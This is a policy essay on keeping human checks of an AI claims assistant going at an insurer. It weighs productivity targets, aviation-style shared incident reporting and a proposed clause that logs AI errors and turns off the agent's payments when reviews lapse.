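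Amazon revised its guidance for software engineers that October. Its author, the senior engineer Terk Terkowitz, called token counts a "deeply flawed" measure of productivity. Under the guidance, engineers whose work does not benefit from AI should explain why to their managers, and Terkowitz described this lack of benefit as "a finding, not a failing". This is close to what a step-down rule needs, since it lets people stop using the tool without apologising.

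But Amazon kept its measures of AI use, saying that they correlate well with results that matter. It encourages managers to compare the heaviest users with the lightest, asking whether the heavy users produce more and why the light users use AI so little. These are reasonable questions, but an engineer can avoid being asked about low use by using more AI, and the correlation does not show that doing so would improve the work.

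Cost is now pushing some employers to use less AI. The Irish Times' *Companies rethinking approach of pushing staff to just use AI more* (2026) describes incentives changing as companies receive their AI bills, and Osmonbekov cites an unnamed company that accidentally spent $500 million on Claude in a month. Spending cuts will not necessarily preserve skills, because a company trying to save money will remove AI where it costs most, which may not be where staff need practice.

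### Whether practice survives a productivity target

Suppose each claims handler works 37.5 hours a week and has a target of 50 claims. The team spends ten hours a week on unaided practice and scoring it, just over eight on second decisions on large refusals, and more than three on checking 20 drafts at ten minutes each. That comes to about 2.2 hours per handler, or nearly 6% of the week. If the target stays at 50, handlers have to make up those hours by reading everything else faster, which would weaken the monitoring the rules are meant to protect.

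The insurer could avoid this by cutting the target to 47, or by counting time spent on practice and checks as completed work. It should also leave unaided claims out of any measure of AI use, because otherwise a handler who does both practice claims each week will look slightly reluctant to use AI.

Airlines have targets too, and managers at one airline that Degani and Wiener studied pushed automation partly to save fuel. But no US airline can undercut its rivals by skipping proficiency checks, because the checks are mandatory for all of them. An insurer that drops its practice scheme immediately starts saving about £15,600 a year, while any loss of skill may take years to show. I expect a voluntary scheme to be among the first things cut in a bad year unless someone outside the team can insist on it.

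### Who could stand in for a regulator

Liability insurers could ask to see an employer's audit results and charge more if there are none. A law firm might take a higher premium more seriously than a guideline. But insurers need to know which practices reduce losses, and the evidence for most of the practices discussed here is thin, so they may reward whatever is easiest to document.

Large clients can require checks in their contracts. A company that buys insurance for its staff could demand the insurer's claims error rates every quarter, though a family with one home policy could not. But clients also like low prices, and may press a supplier to use more AI without asking how it checks the results.

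Professional bodies have more power where people need a licence to work. They can discipline a lawyer or a doctor, but most claims handlers are not licensed. Of the remaining substitutes for a regulator, the insurer's own reviews are the cheapest for the claims team, and shared reporting is the most likely to reveal something new.

In *Taking Off with AI*, Bondi-Kelly and colleagues (2023) proposed using aviation's reporting approach for AI in healthcare. They wanted regulators to learn from mistakes through regular feedback, and people across the health system to have incentives to report failures. They also wanted health workers to train, retrain and gain accreditation in working with AI.

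Healthcare has since taken a step in that direction. In 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI issued guidance that recommends reporting AI safety events voluntarily and without identifying those involved. This resembles the pilots' system, but the guidance is itself voluntary, and recommending reports does not by itself create a working system that changes what hospitals do. The public AI Incident Database also collects AI failures across many industries, but it relies heavily on news coverage, so it is unlikely to include a wrongly refused insurance claim for a burst pipe.

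Insurers that use the same assistant would gain a lot from pooling their reports. Suppose the assistant makes a particular serious error in one claim out of 20,000. The claims team handles about 26,000 claims a year, so the error would occur about 1.3 times a year. But the team's weekly check covers only 4% of drafts, so it would find the error about once in 19 years. Twenty such teams would together find it about once a year, and by sharing reports they could all then look for it.

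Employers would need someone they trust to run a shared pool of reports, as NASA does for pilots. Competing insurers may not want to admit their mistakes to each other, and staff will not report much if their managers can identify and punish them. The system also needs someone whose job is to act on the reports. The Asiana instructor who knew about the autothrottle's exception told his students, but the warning never reached the manuals.

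### A clause on incidents and review dates

The clause borrows the idea of a lapsed qualification, so that missing a review costs the people who missed it:

> Anyone who finds a wrong decision or payment, or an AI error that a colleague caught in time, records it the same day. The record gives the type of claim, the software version, the AI's mistake, what revealed it and how long it took to surface. The insurer keeps the original draft and the agent's log for two years. Nobody faces discipline for an honest mistake they report. If an error costs a policyholder more than £1,000, or the same error appears in three claims within a month, someone from outside the team investigates within ten working days. The team leader replies in writing with what will change. The insurer removes anything that identifies the customer or handler, then sends the details to the software supplier and to any shared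 reporting scheme it has joined. Time spent on practice, checks and records counts towards each handler's target. The insurer's compliance officer and the team review all their AI rules every six months and whenever the AI model changes. They keep, change or drop each rule and write down why. If a review is more than a month late, the compliance officer turns off the agent's payments until it takes place.

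The compliance officer controls the switch because the team leader has a productivity target. Senior managers could still overrule the officer, though they would have to do so openly, whereas an airline could not overrule the FAA. The two-year period is a guess, based on the many months it can take to discover a wrong refusal, and the insurer should check it against data protection law.

### Evidence that voluntary rules hold

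The first test of such a rule is whether the team returns to it after a bad month. If a winter storm doubles the workload, the team may understandably complete only eight of its 20 unaided claims a week. If it is still completing eight in the spring, the rule has lapsed, even if it remains in the policy document. A change of team leader is another good test, since many rules are dropped once the person who cared about them leaves.

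The incident log needs to be checked against the expected number of near misses too, because an empty log could mean either that little went wrong or that handlers didn't report it. In the earlier example, the assistant produces ten wrong drafts a week and handlers catch six, so a log with one entry for the week would be missing most of the near misses. The insurer can also count how many incidents led to a rule change, since a team that records 300 errors a year and never changes anything isn't learning from them.

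None of this shows whether a legal duty would work better. A large insurer in the EU could find out more after December 2027, when the oversight duty will apply to new AI systems for pricing life insurance but not to those for handling home claims. It could give its life pricing and home claims departments the same schedule of checks a year beforehand, then compare how many each completes before and after the duty starts. Because the departments differ, the change in each would matter more than the totals. If the claims department keeps up its checks as well as the pricing department does, employers may not need a regulator to sustain such rules. If completion holds steady in pricing but falls in claims, that would be a good reason to extend the duty.
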